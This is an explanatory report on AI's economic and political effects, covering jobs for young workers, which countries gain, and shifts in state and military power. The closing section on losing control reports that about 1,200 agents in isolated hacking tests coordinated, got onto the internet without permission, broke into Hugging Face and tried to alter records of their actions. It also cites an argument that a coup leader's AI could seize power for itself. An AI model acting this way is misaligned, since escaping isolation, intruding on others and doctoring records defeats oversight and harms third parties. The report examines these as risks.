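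This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. It is much weaker evidence about the later part, because the data end in December 2024, before agents were in wide use. Even where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied the chatbots and trained people to use them, only 28% of workers used them daily. The comparison could also miss employers that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such hiring freezes, or changes in the wider economy, may explain the overall decline. A Norwegian study based on records of all employers and employees also found no solid evidence that AI had displaced young workers, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026).

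Newer evidence on agents suggests the opposite. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) studied listed American firms after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, in September 2025. Over the next six months, growth in job advertisements was 4.7% lower at firms one standard deviation more exposed to agents. The difference was in junior and mid-level jobs, with no clear change in senior ones.

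The study's weak point is how it measured exposure. It had no data on which firms used agents, so it used whether a firm's share price tended to move with weekly growth in agent use on one AI service. Each estimate uses about 26 weeks of prices, and a share price can move with AI news for many reasons. In the study's wider data, the effect was largest in the health industry, which is not where coding agents would be expected to matter most. Firms with higher exposure scores were slightly more likely to mention AI agents in later filings, which is some evidence that the measure picks up something real.

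None of these studies finds that pay in exposed jobs has fallen. Borri and colleagues find no decline in advertised wages. In the ADP data, base pay has changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, although the figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs. Danish chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already did before chatbots existed, and Humlum and Vestergaard rule out any average effect on earnings above 2%. Employers are often slow to change pay, so a fall in demand for beginners may show up first as fewer vacancies, which would hurt people looking for a first job even if wages held steady.

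Some Danish workers may have gained by changing occupation. Chatbot users were more likely to have switched, often into office support or IT support, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But people usually change occupation because the new job pays better, so most of that gain might have happened without AI.

### How a tool can help beginners and cost them jobs

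Suppose a support team answers 1,000 chats a day, with 20 senior agents handling 30 each and 20 juniors handling 20 each. An AI assistant raises each junior's output by 30%, to 26 chats, but does nothing for the seniors. The juniors have gained most and the skill gap has narrowed, but the team now needs only 16 juniors to answer the same 1,000 chats. The firm can reduce the team without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the next four juniors who leave. It would keep all forty people busy only if better service brought in 12% more chats.

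The firm might instead replace some seniors with juniors, who now do nearly as much for less money. That would be good for beginners, and it would be likely if AI stayed an assistant that someone had to operate. An agent changes the firm's choice, because a senior can give it the drafting and checking that a junior used to do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent, cites research arguing that delegation makes supervision more important and expertise more valuable.

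Experiments can't show which of these an employer will choose, since the researchers decide how many people take part. They are good evidence of what a person can do with a tool, but weak evidence about systems that replace people, because they measure the output of workers who still have the task. If AI answered every chat, there would be no agents left to become more productive. Early gains could also be followed by losses, as in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages rise for a long time before automation makes them collapse.

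*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one trial at Alibaba that comes closer to replacing workers with AI. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, while 345 others answered all their chats themselves. Alibaba counted a suitable chat towards a worker's pay whether the agent or the worker had handled it. The trial could measure speed and quality under those terms, but not how many supervisors the company would want a few years later, or what it would pay them.

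Freelance markets can show AI replacing workers sooner, because a client who no longer needs a writer stops hiring one. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also cites research that found a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation, while demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

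## Which countries stand to gain

AI can shift income between countries as well as between workers and owners. For example, a client in one country may save money by replacing a freelance translator in another with AI. Some people expect most of the gains to go to the countries that own the leading models, chips and data centres. Others expect them to go to the countries that use AI most widely, wherever it comes from.

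Industrialisation greatly widened the income gap between Britain and India. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the American president's Council of Economic Advisers raises the possibility that AI will open a similar gap between the countries that lead in it and the rest.

### Who owns AI and who uses it

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the AI clusters that Epoch AI tracks, and China had 15%. This dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total, according to the online tracker *US vs China*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, based on Epoch AI's records of chip ownership and measured by the power the chips draw. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to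 Epoch AI. Some of their data centres are abroad, so American companies own more computing power than is located in the United States.

A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg shows that American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the computation used to train leading models. *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between the two countries' best models narrowed from at least 17.5 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7 points in March 2026. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, but that figure excludes the Chinese government's large spending.

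Neither the United States nor China controls everything it needs for AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* points out that China needs the chips Nvidia designs, while Nvidia relies on critical minerals from China.

Countries rank very differently by use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Microsoft report estimating that 16.3% of people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, and the United States came 24th. But in countries with a high share of users, many may use AI only for minor tasks, such as finding recipes. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 27% did not use AI and only 7% used it significantly.

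Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity and account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). Middle-income countries account for 40% of ChatGPT use, even though they own few data centres.

### Whether the leader could pull away

The most extreme version of the case for ownership depends on growth that keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative, describes a scenario in which AI can do all mental and physical work and each economy grows faster as it gets larger.

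Suppose one country produces 60% of world output and grows by 6% a year, while the rest of the world produces 40% and grows by 4%. If growth rates stayed the same, the leader's share would rise slowly, to about 65% after ten years. If each economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size, the leader's share would be 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 93% after sixteen.

The leading country has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and form a larger economy. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would be about 73%. But Britain started with a much smaller share, so its rise is a weak guide to how much a country that already has a quarter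 could gain.

Forethought thinks copying by other countries is the most serious objection to the idea that the leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. A country behind the leader can adopt inventions without paying for the research, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. The leader would also want to sell its AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. If several American companies competed to run a German factory's machines, the factory's owners might keep most of the gain, and the new robots would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would have good reason to resist that effort, because they would have to give up profitable sales.

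### The case for wide use

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, whether or not they had invented it. He compares this with the more common explanation, that a country rises by dominating a few new industries.

Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy and raised productivity more there. Ding thinks the decisive advantage was a broad supply of ordinary engineers. Mechanics' institutes in Britain trained them through evening lectures, and American universities later trained them through computer science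 degrees. For the same reason, he expects the United States to do better than China with AI. The United States ranks 24th in AI use, which seems to conflict with this forecast, although his evidence is about businesses and engineers, not the general public.

In a 2025 roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues), Daniel Drezner objected that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will spread everywhere. Ding replied that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many fields have patents that mention a technology.

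Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted Ding to say beforehand which kinds of training work, instead of inferring it from the countries that succeeded. Ding accepts that he doesn't specify this. His theory therefore gives governments a sensible general aim, but is much less useful for predicting which country will achieve it.

David Kang doubted the Japanese case because Japan had about half the American population, so it would have needed twice the American income per person to become the larger economy. Ding answered that he was comparing efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China now. Japan was a serious rival, but its failure to overtake the United States is weak evidence about diffusion because its smaller population made overtaking much harder.

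AI may also differ from earlier technologies. A manufacturer owned the steam engine it bought, but one that rents an AI model from an American company could lose access or face higher prices. Wei and Solingen ask whether this dependence could hold countries back. They also ask whether AI might spread by itself if it replaces workers quickly, which would make a large supply of engineers less important.

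Ding asks which great power will lead, but a small country can become much richer by using AI well without overtaking anyone. Even the owners of AI need other people to use it. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) describes a scenario in which only the large computing companies and a few specialists adopt AI. Returns then level off, leaving the economy vulnerable once the investment boom ends.

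### Estimates for the coming decade

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that effective adoption of AI could add up to half a percentage point to yearly world growth over the medium term. The OECD estimates a gain of 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points in yearly productivity growth for its members, which are mostly rich countries. In a Reuters report carried by Financial Express, Era Dabla-Norris of the IMF said that evidence of gains across whole economies was still limited, and Stefano Scarpetta of the OECD said that actual use lagged far behind what was possible.

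The World Bank explains that such estimates, like Acemoglu's, depend mainly on the share of tasks that AI improves and the size of the gain on each. American studies put the share of tasks that will become more productive at 5–15%, and the Bank thinks it is probably lower in poorer countries, where fewer people work in offices.

The Bank took its figures for AI from the existing literature, mostly studies of the United States, and set them beside estimates for earlier technologies:

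| Technology | Added to productivity growth each year | Length of the effect | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification, Europe | 0.9 points | 12 years | 11% |
| Computers and communications, United States | 0.5 points | 12 years | 6% |
| AI, lowest estimate | 0.07 points | about 10 years | 0.7% |
| AI, midpoint | 0.6 points | about 10 years | 6% |
| AI, optimistic estimate | about 1 point | about 10 years | 10% |

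The last column shows the yearly gains compounded. On the midpoint estimate, the gains from AI would be about as large as those from computers and roughly half as large as those from electrification.

The Bank then added these gains to its forecast of world productivity growth, 0.8% a year, for 2026 to 2039. The midpoint would make output about 9% larger by 2039, and an extra percentage point a year would make it 15% larger. In a third scenario, the whole world matches the fastest ten years of productivity growth on record, 2.7% a year, and output is about 30% larger. The Bank assumes the same improvement in every country, which it calls especially optimistic for poorer ones. It also leaves out the investment required and any effects on trade, so the exercise cannot show who would gain at someone else's expense.

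In October 2026 the Financial Times published a survey, reprinted in the Uruguayan weekly Búsqueda, of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. 54% expected large economic benefits and significant productivity gains in many or almost all G20 economies over the next decade. Their main reason was that firms everywhere can adopt AI, as they did electricity and computers. Jumana Saleheen of the asset manager Vanguard called the adopting countries "second winners", because their gains come later.

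This is decent evidence that economists think wide use matters more than ownership, at least for large economies, but the majority is narrow and "large" is not quantified. The G20 also includes very few of the poorest countries. Thirty-two respondents, about a third, warned that African countries could fall behind because of weak infrastructure. According to the article, the World Bank found that AI's benefits could exceed those of electrification, but this is true only of the optimistic estimate and the record-growth scenario.

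### How poorer countries could lose

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could make some countries poorer in absolute terms. For about half a century, countries in East Asia and elsewhere grew by selling goods that their workers could make more cheaply than workers in rich countries. If machines can do the same work for even less, countries that rely on low wages would lose that advantage. Their exports would then sell for less relative to their imports, a fall in their terms of trade.

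Suppose it costs an American company $8 to have an American answer a customer's call and $3 to have someone in Manila do it. If AI can answer the call for $1, the company saves another $2, but the Philippines loses $3 of export income. Filipino agents can keep the work only by charging less than $1 or by handling calls that AI can't. The United States could tax the company's extra profit to compensate a displaced American worker, but the Philippine government can't tax that profit to compensate a Filipino one, and there is no world government to do it.

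The Philippines earned about $38 billion from outsourced services in 2024, or roughly 8% of its GDP, and the industry employed about 1.8 million people. If AI replaced half of this business and the displaced workers found no other work, the direct loss would be about 4% of GDP. If AI also raised productivity in the rest of the economy by 0.6% a year, the World Bank's midpoint, the gain would make up for the loss in about seven years, or fourteen at half that rate. The country could therefore gain overall, but call-centre workers might not, and higher productivity at home would not necessarily replace the foreign currency that pays for imports.

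So far AI has also helped these workers. The World Bank notes that many of the customer-support agents who resolved 15% more issues an hour with an AI assistant were in the Philippines. Faster agents make the country more competitive as long as the calls still need a person. Philipp Lausberg of the European Policy Centre told the Financial Times that AI could erode part of the Philippines' advantage faster than the country can develop new ones.

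India earns about $200 billion a year from exporting software and related services, roughly 5% of its GDP. Coding agents threaten the routine part of that work. But India also has millions of software engineers, the kind of workforce Ding considers decisive. If they use agents to sell larger projects at lower prices, exports could grow even as each project needs fewer people. These engineers could also help Indian firms adopt AI. However, companies may stop hiring beginners for the routine jobs in which Indian engineers have learned their trade.

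Countries that export clothes or electronics may have more time, because robots still lag behind software. Korinek and Stiglitz think China's economy has changed so much that it may be among the winners. The Council of Economic Advisers cites estimates by Alonso and colleagues that AI could raise American output by 4.7% to 19.5%. The highest estimate is for the case where machines mainly replace unskilled workers, which is also the case where poor countries fall further behind.

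Korinek and Stiglitz make a similar argument about countries that export raw materials. In their simple model, these countries receive a fixed share of world output. If AI helped factories use resources more sparingly and that share fell from 20% to 15%, world output would have to rise by a third for the exporters to be as well off as before. For now, though, the AI boom is increasing demand for electricity and for the minerals in computer hardware, so countries that supply these may gain.

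### What cheap expertise could do

Poor countries may also have the most to gain from cheap advice, because they have few experts. A reliable diagnosis by phone is worth more in a district with one doctor for 10,000 people than in a city with one for every 300. The World Bank describes "small AI", which costs much less to build than the leading models and can run on phones with limited connectivity. It could help farmers identify crop diseases and decide when to apply fertiliser, tutor students individually, and support health workers in remote areas.

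The gains could be large even if the tools are simple. If disease destroys a fifth of a farmer's crop and better advice prevents half of that loss, the harvest rises by 12.5%. In a country where farming is a quarter of the economy, that would be worth about 3% of GDP if every farmer benefited and prices stayed the same. Prices would probably fall as harvests grew, so people who buy food would get part of the gain. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest that developing countries use AI in agriculture and services to replace some of the growth that exports used to provide.

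These gains are possible but haven't been measured, and the experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs suggests that good advice isn't always enough. Those whose businesses were struggling did worse with an AI adviser. A farmer who learns what is killing her maize still has to buy the treatment, and a patient with a correct diagnosis still needs the medicine.

Many people in low-income countries also can't use the tools yet, since only one in four used the internet in 2022. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports the World Bank's concern that debt and years of weak investment have left these countries little capacity to build the infrastructure and skills they need.

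Low-income countries have less to lose from AI. The World Bank cites estimates that AI could affect 26% of their jobs, compared with about 60% in advanced economies. Ethiopia, one of the countries the Financial Times respondents worried about, could gain from better farming and still fall further behind the United States. The Philippines faces a different risk because it already earns income from work that AI can do.

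## How political and military power could shift

A country can grow richer from AI while most of its citizens lose influence over their government. It can also use its new wealth against other countries. The evidence on both points is mostly argument and historical comparison, because no state has yet governed, raised taxes or fought without large numbers of people. The few direct tests cover narrow questions, such as whether AI is better at breaking into computers or at defending them.

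### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. Governments need workers to tax, officials to carry out policy, and soldiers and police who are willing to obey. This gives governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator can't treat soldiers or their families too badly, because the soldiers might refuse to protect him.

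AI could weaken all of these constraints. If machines produced most of a country's output, the government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. Automated surveillance could detect a protest before it grew, and automated weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their relatives.

Power could shift to AI systems without anyone planning it. A ministry might adopt AI because it is cheaper than staff, and an army because a rival army already has. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but AI systems draft the laws and advise the ministers, and hardly anyone can follow how they reach their conclusions. In the worse outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. Redistribution would help with incomes, but households living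 on a basic income would be vulnerable because they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare such a state to one that lives on oil. They argue that AI able to replace workers would be expensive to develop, belong to a few companies and states, and bring in money without a productive population. Political scientists call countries that live on such income rentier states, and many have neglected their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because it doesn't run out, so rulers would have no reason to prepare for life without it, and because it could replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still needs.

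The comparison with oil states applies mainly to a late stage of automation. Oil supplies about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, according to Drago and Laine. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and his co-authors built for 2030, workers still earn 45% of American income, so a government that taxed all income at one rate would get almost half of its revenue from wages.

### What happened in oil states

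Oil-rich autocracies differ widely in how far they have reduced child deaths. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, tested one explanation for such differences by comparing welfare in oil-rich and oil-poor countries that faced different kinds of rebellion. Welfare improved where a movement threatened to take over the central government, but only in oil-rich countries. This makes Oman's success a less reassuring precedent for AI. If its rulers were generous because they feared a revolt, automated police could remove that motive.

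Norway is a more hopeful example. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that oil may have harmed democracy only in certain places or periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s. Victor Menaldo, in *The Institutions Curse*, goes further and argues that bad institutions caused the harm people blame on oil.

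Like Norway before its oil income arrived, existing democracies already have courts, parties and a free press. But Norway's institutions relied on people who could refuse an illegal order or leak a document. The history of oil can't show whether such institutions would survive once machines did those people's jobs.

Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet the United States spends about 9% of its GDP on Social Security and Medicare, mostly for them. They vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to be old one day. Economic usefulness is therefore not the only source of political influence, although retired people's votes count within a system that working people still run and defend.

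### Seizing power with few helpers

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow. Officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Seizing power now requires thousands of people to go along with it, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group commanding a large AI workforce might no longer need these people's cooperation. The group could come from a government, an army or an AI company.

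For this to work, the group's AI would have to be far better than everyone else's. Rivals could prevent that by copying quickly. A May 2026 estimate that Chan and colleagues cite puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones. But such a short gap protects people less if progress speeds up. If AI research ran ten times as fast and copying still took four months, the leader would be ahead by the equivalent of more than three years of today's progress.

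Another reply is that governments can regulate a company or take it over, since its data centres are in some country and depend on that country's power grid. Forethought considers whether a company with a monopoly on the best AI could outgrow the world before anyone stopped it. In its example, the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, so its factories and robots would have to double every month. The author estimated that they would double in about a year, so the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if AI research first accelerates by itself.

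But seizing the company would give the government control of its AI, so this reply is much less reassuring if the danger comes from a president or a general. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law, and giving other branches of government and citizens' groups capable systems of their own. They also warn that badly written rules could let a government slow down every developer except one it favoured. Nobody has tested these safeguards against a serious attempt to take power.

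### Turning faster growth into military power

If two countries start with equal economies and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first economy will be about ten times as large after ten years. If the faster-growing country then spent 3% of its output on its armed forces, the slower one would have to spend about 31% to match it. After three years, the first economy would be only twice as large. If the slower country had copied the technology by then and grew just as fast afterwards, its economy would remain half the size of the leader's.

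A country with a large economy can't always make smaller ones obey. North Korea's output is far less than 1% of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an attack on it very dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. An economy ten times the size of a rival's might not provide one. But Chan and colleagues think a modest lead in military research could become decisive in some areas, such as cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might attack the leader, or threaten to, before its lead became decisive.

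A country's chance of outgrowing the others depends largely on whether it could stop them from copying its technology. Forethought notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, and could extend their export controls on AI chips. No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would damage the leader's economy. But if the break reduced the leader's output to a third, and output then doubled every year, output would return to its earlier level in about nineteen months. Forethought also suggests that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed most of the energy and materials in space.

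Members of such an alliance would have reason to hesitate, because once half the world had left the other half behind, a majority of the winners could do the same to the other winners. Forethought doubts that this risk would stop countries with a shared ideology, and it wouldn't stop a country acting alone.

Current American policy, as the Council of Economic Advisers describes it, is to seek global dominance through technology exports. This would spread American AI abroad instead of keeping it at home, but selling AI can still bring power over the buyers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the centre of a network can cut others off or monitor what passes through it. A few firms in one or two countries control access to AI. A country that relied on them to run its hospitals and tax office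 could face a serious threat even without a military attack.

Secrets might also become easier to keep. A commenter on Forethought's essay argues that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems did the research, because few or no people would know anything worth stealing. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow the rest of the world, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This would weaken the best objection to a runaway lead, but the argument assumes that companies would let AI do the research with almost no people watching.

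### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Cheap AI could also help small groups against states. Researchers discuss this in terms of the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes as a comparison of how much each side must invest to win.

Whatever tools they use, hackers need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all, and hackers can repeat an unreliable attack until it works. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes one of the few direct tests of attackers' advantage, a contest in which AI agents attacked and defended computers against live opponents. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the computer's services running, attackers' and defenders' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is evidence against a large advantage for attackers when conditions are equal, but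 they seldom are for real defenders.

Suppose an AI tool can find 90 of the 100 flaws in a program. A software company that runs it before release can fix those 90, leaving attackers only the ten that are hardest to find. A hospital that takes six months to install the fixes leaves all 90 open during that time, and attackers can find them with the same tool. *Sovereign by necessity?* likewise suggests that well-resourced defenders may gain while weaker organisations and states fall further behind. Small groups could therefore become more dangerous to a hospital or a poor country even as the strongest states became safer.

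Attackers may have a bigger advantage in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

Open models make it harder for one government or company to monopolise AI, but they also give terrorists and hostile states access to it, an objection raised in 80,000 Hours' interview with the policy analyst Anton Leicht. A few successful attacks could lead voters to accept much closer surveillance, and weapons that small groups could afford would then strengthen the state.

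### Whether slow adoption would protect existing checks

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. Organisations and safety rules change slowly, so courts, regulators and voters would have time to respond. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan recommends making society more resilient and helping AI to spread. According to a summary of the project, trying to restrict AI to a few trusted hands would itself concentrate power and create dangerous single points of failure. In an essay for the Knight Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that very capable AI would make it possible to run a bureaucracy without people.

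If adoption is slow, a sudden seizure of power or a runaway national lead becomes much less likely, because rivals have time to catch up and institutions have time to adapt. Slow adoption is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on speed. If a government replaced 5% of its remaining officials with AI each year, only about 13% would be left after forty years, though no single year would look like a turning point. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the general point that a change can be slow and still unlike any earlier one.

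People might resist while they still had the power to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. For example, millions of unemployed voters could elect a government that restricted AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. Their argument is strongest where countries compete hard and weakest where voters in several large countries object at the same time.

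### If people lose control of AI

Power might shift to AI systems rather than to any human group. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over AI research, fewer people will understand the systems well enough to notice faults, and a faulty system could pass its faults on to successors it helped to build. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation. They coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident shows that agents can act together outside their instructions, but it is much weaker evidence that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

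People could also lose control even if every AI system obeyed. Kulveit and colleagues think each AI might do its job correctly while the economy and the state drifted away from what people want. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgment is that there is a 50% chance humanity will gradually hand over control in a way that ends in extinction.

In such an outcome, the owners of AI companies would lose along with the people their machines had put out of work. A coup leader might lose too. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and few people would be able to keep it in check, so the AI could easily take power for itself.

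This risk depends partly on the pace of development, which a small number of people currently decide. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to pace their work on new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. President Trump dismissed such concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, although leading companies agreed to voluntary standards and outside auditors. In October he put his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force with 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do. Clayton had already rejected a pause, Asianet Newsable reports. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high."

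His argument depends on how much racing adds to the risk of losing control. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of being first, and whichever is first has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI. Each then has a 47.5% chance of winning and staying in control. If one country rushes, raising its chance of being first to 70% but its risk of losing control if it wins to 35%, its chance of winning and staying in control falls to 45.5%. If rushing raises that risk only to 20%, its chance instead rises to 56%, but the overall chance that the winner loses control roughly triples, from 5% to 15.5%, which endangers everyone, including the rushing country's own citizens.
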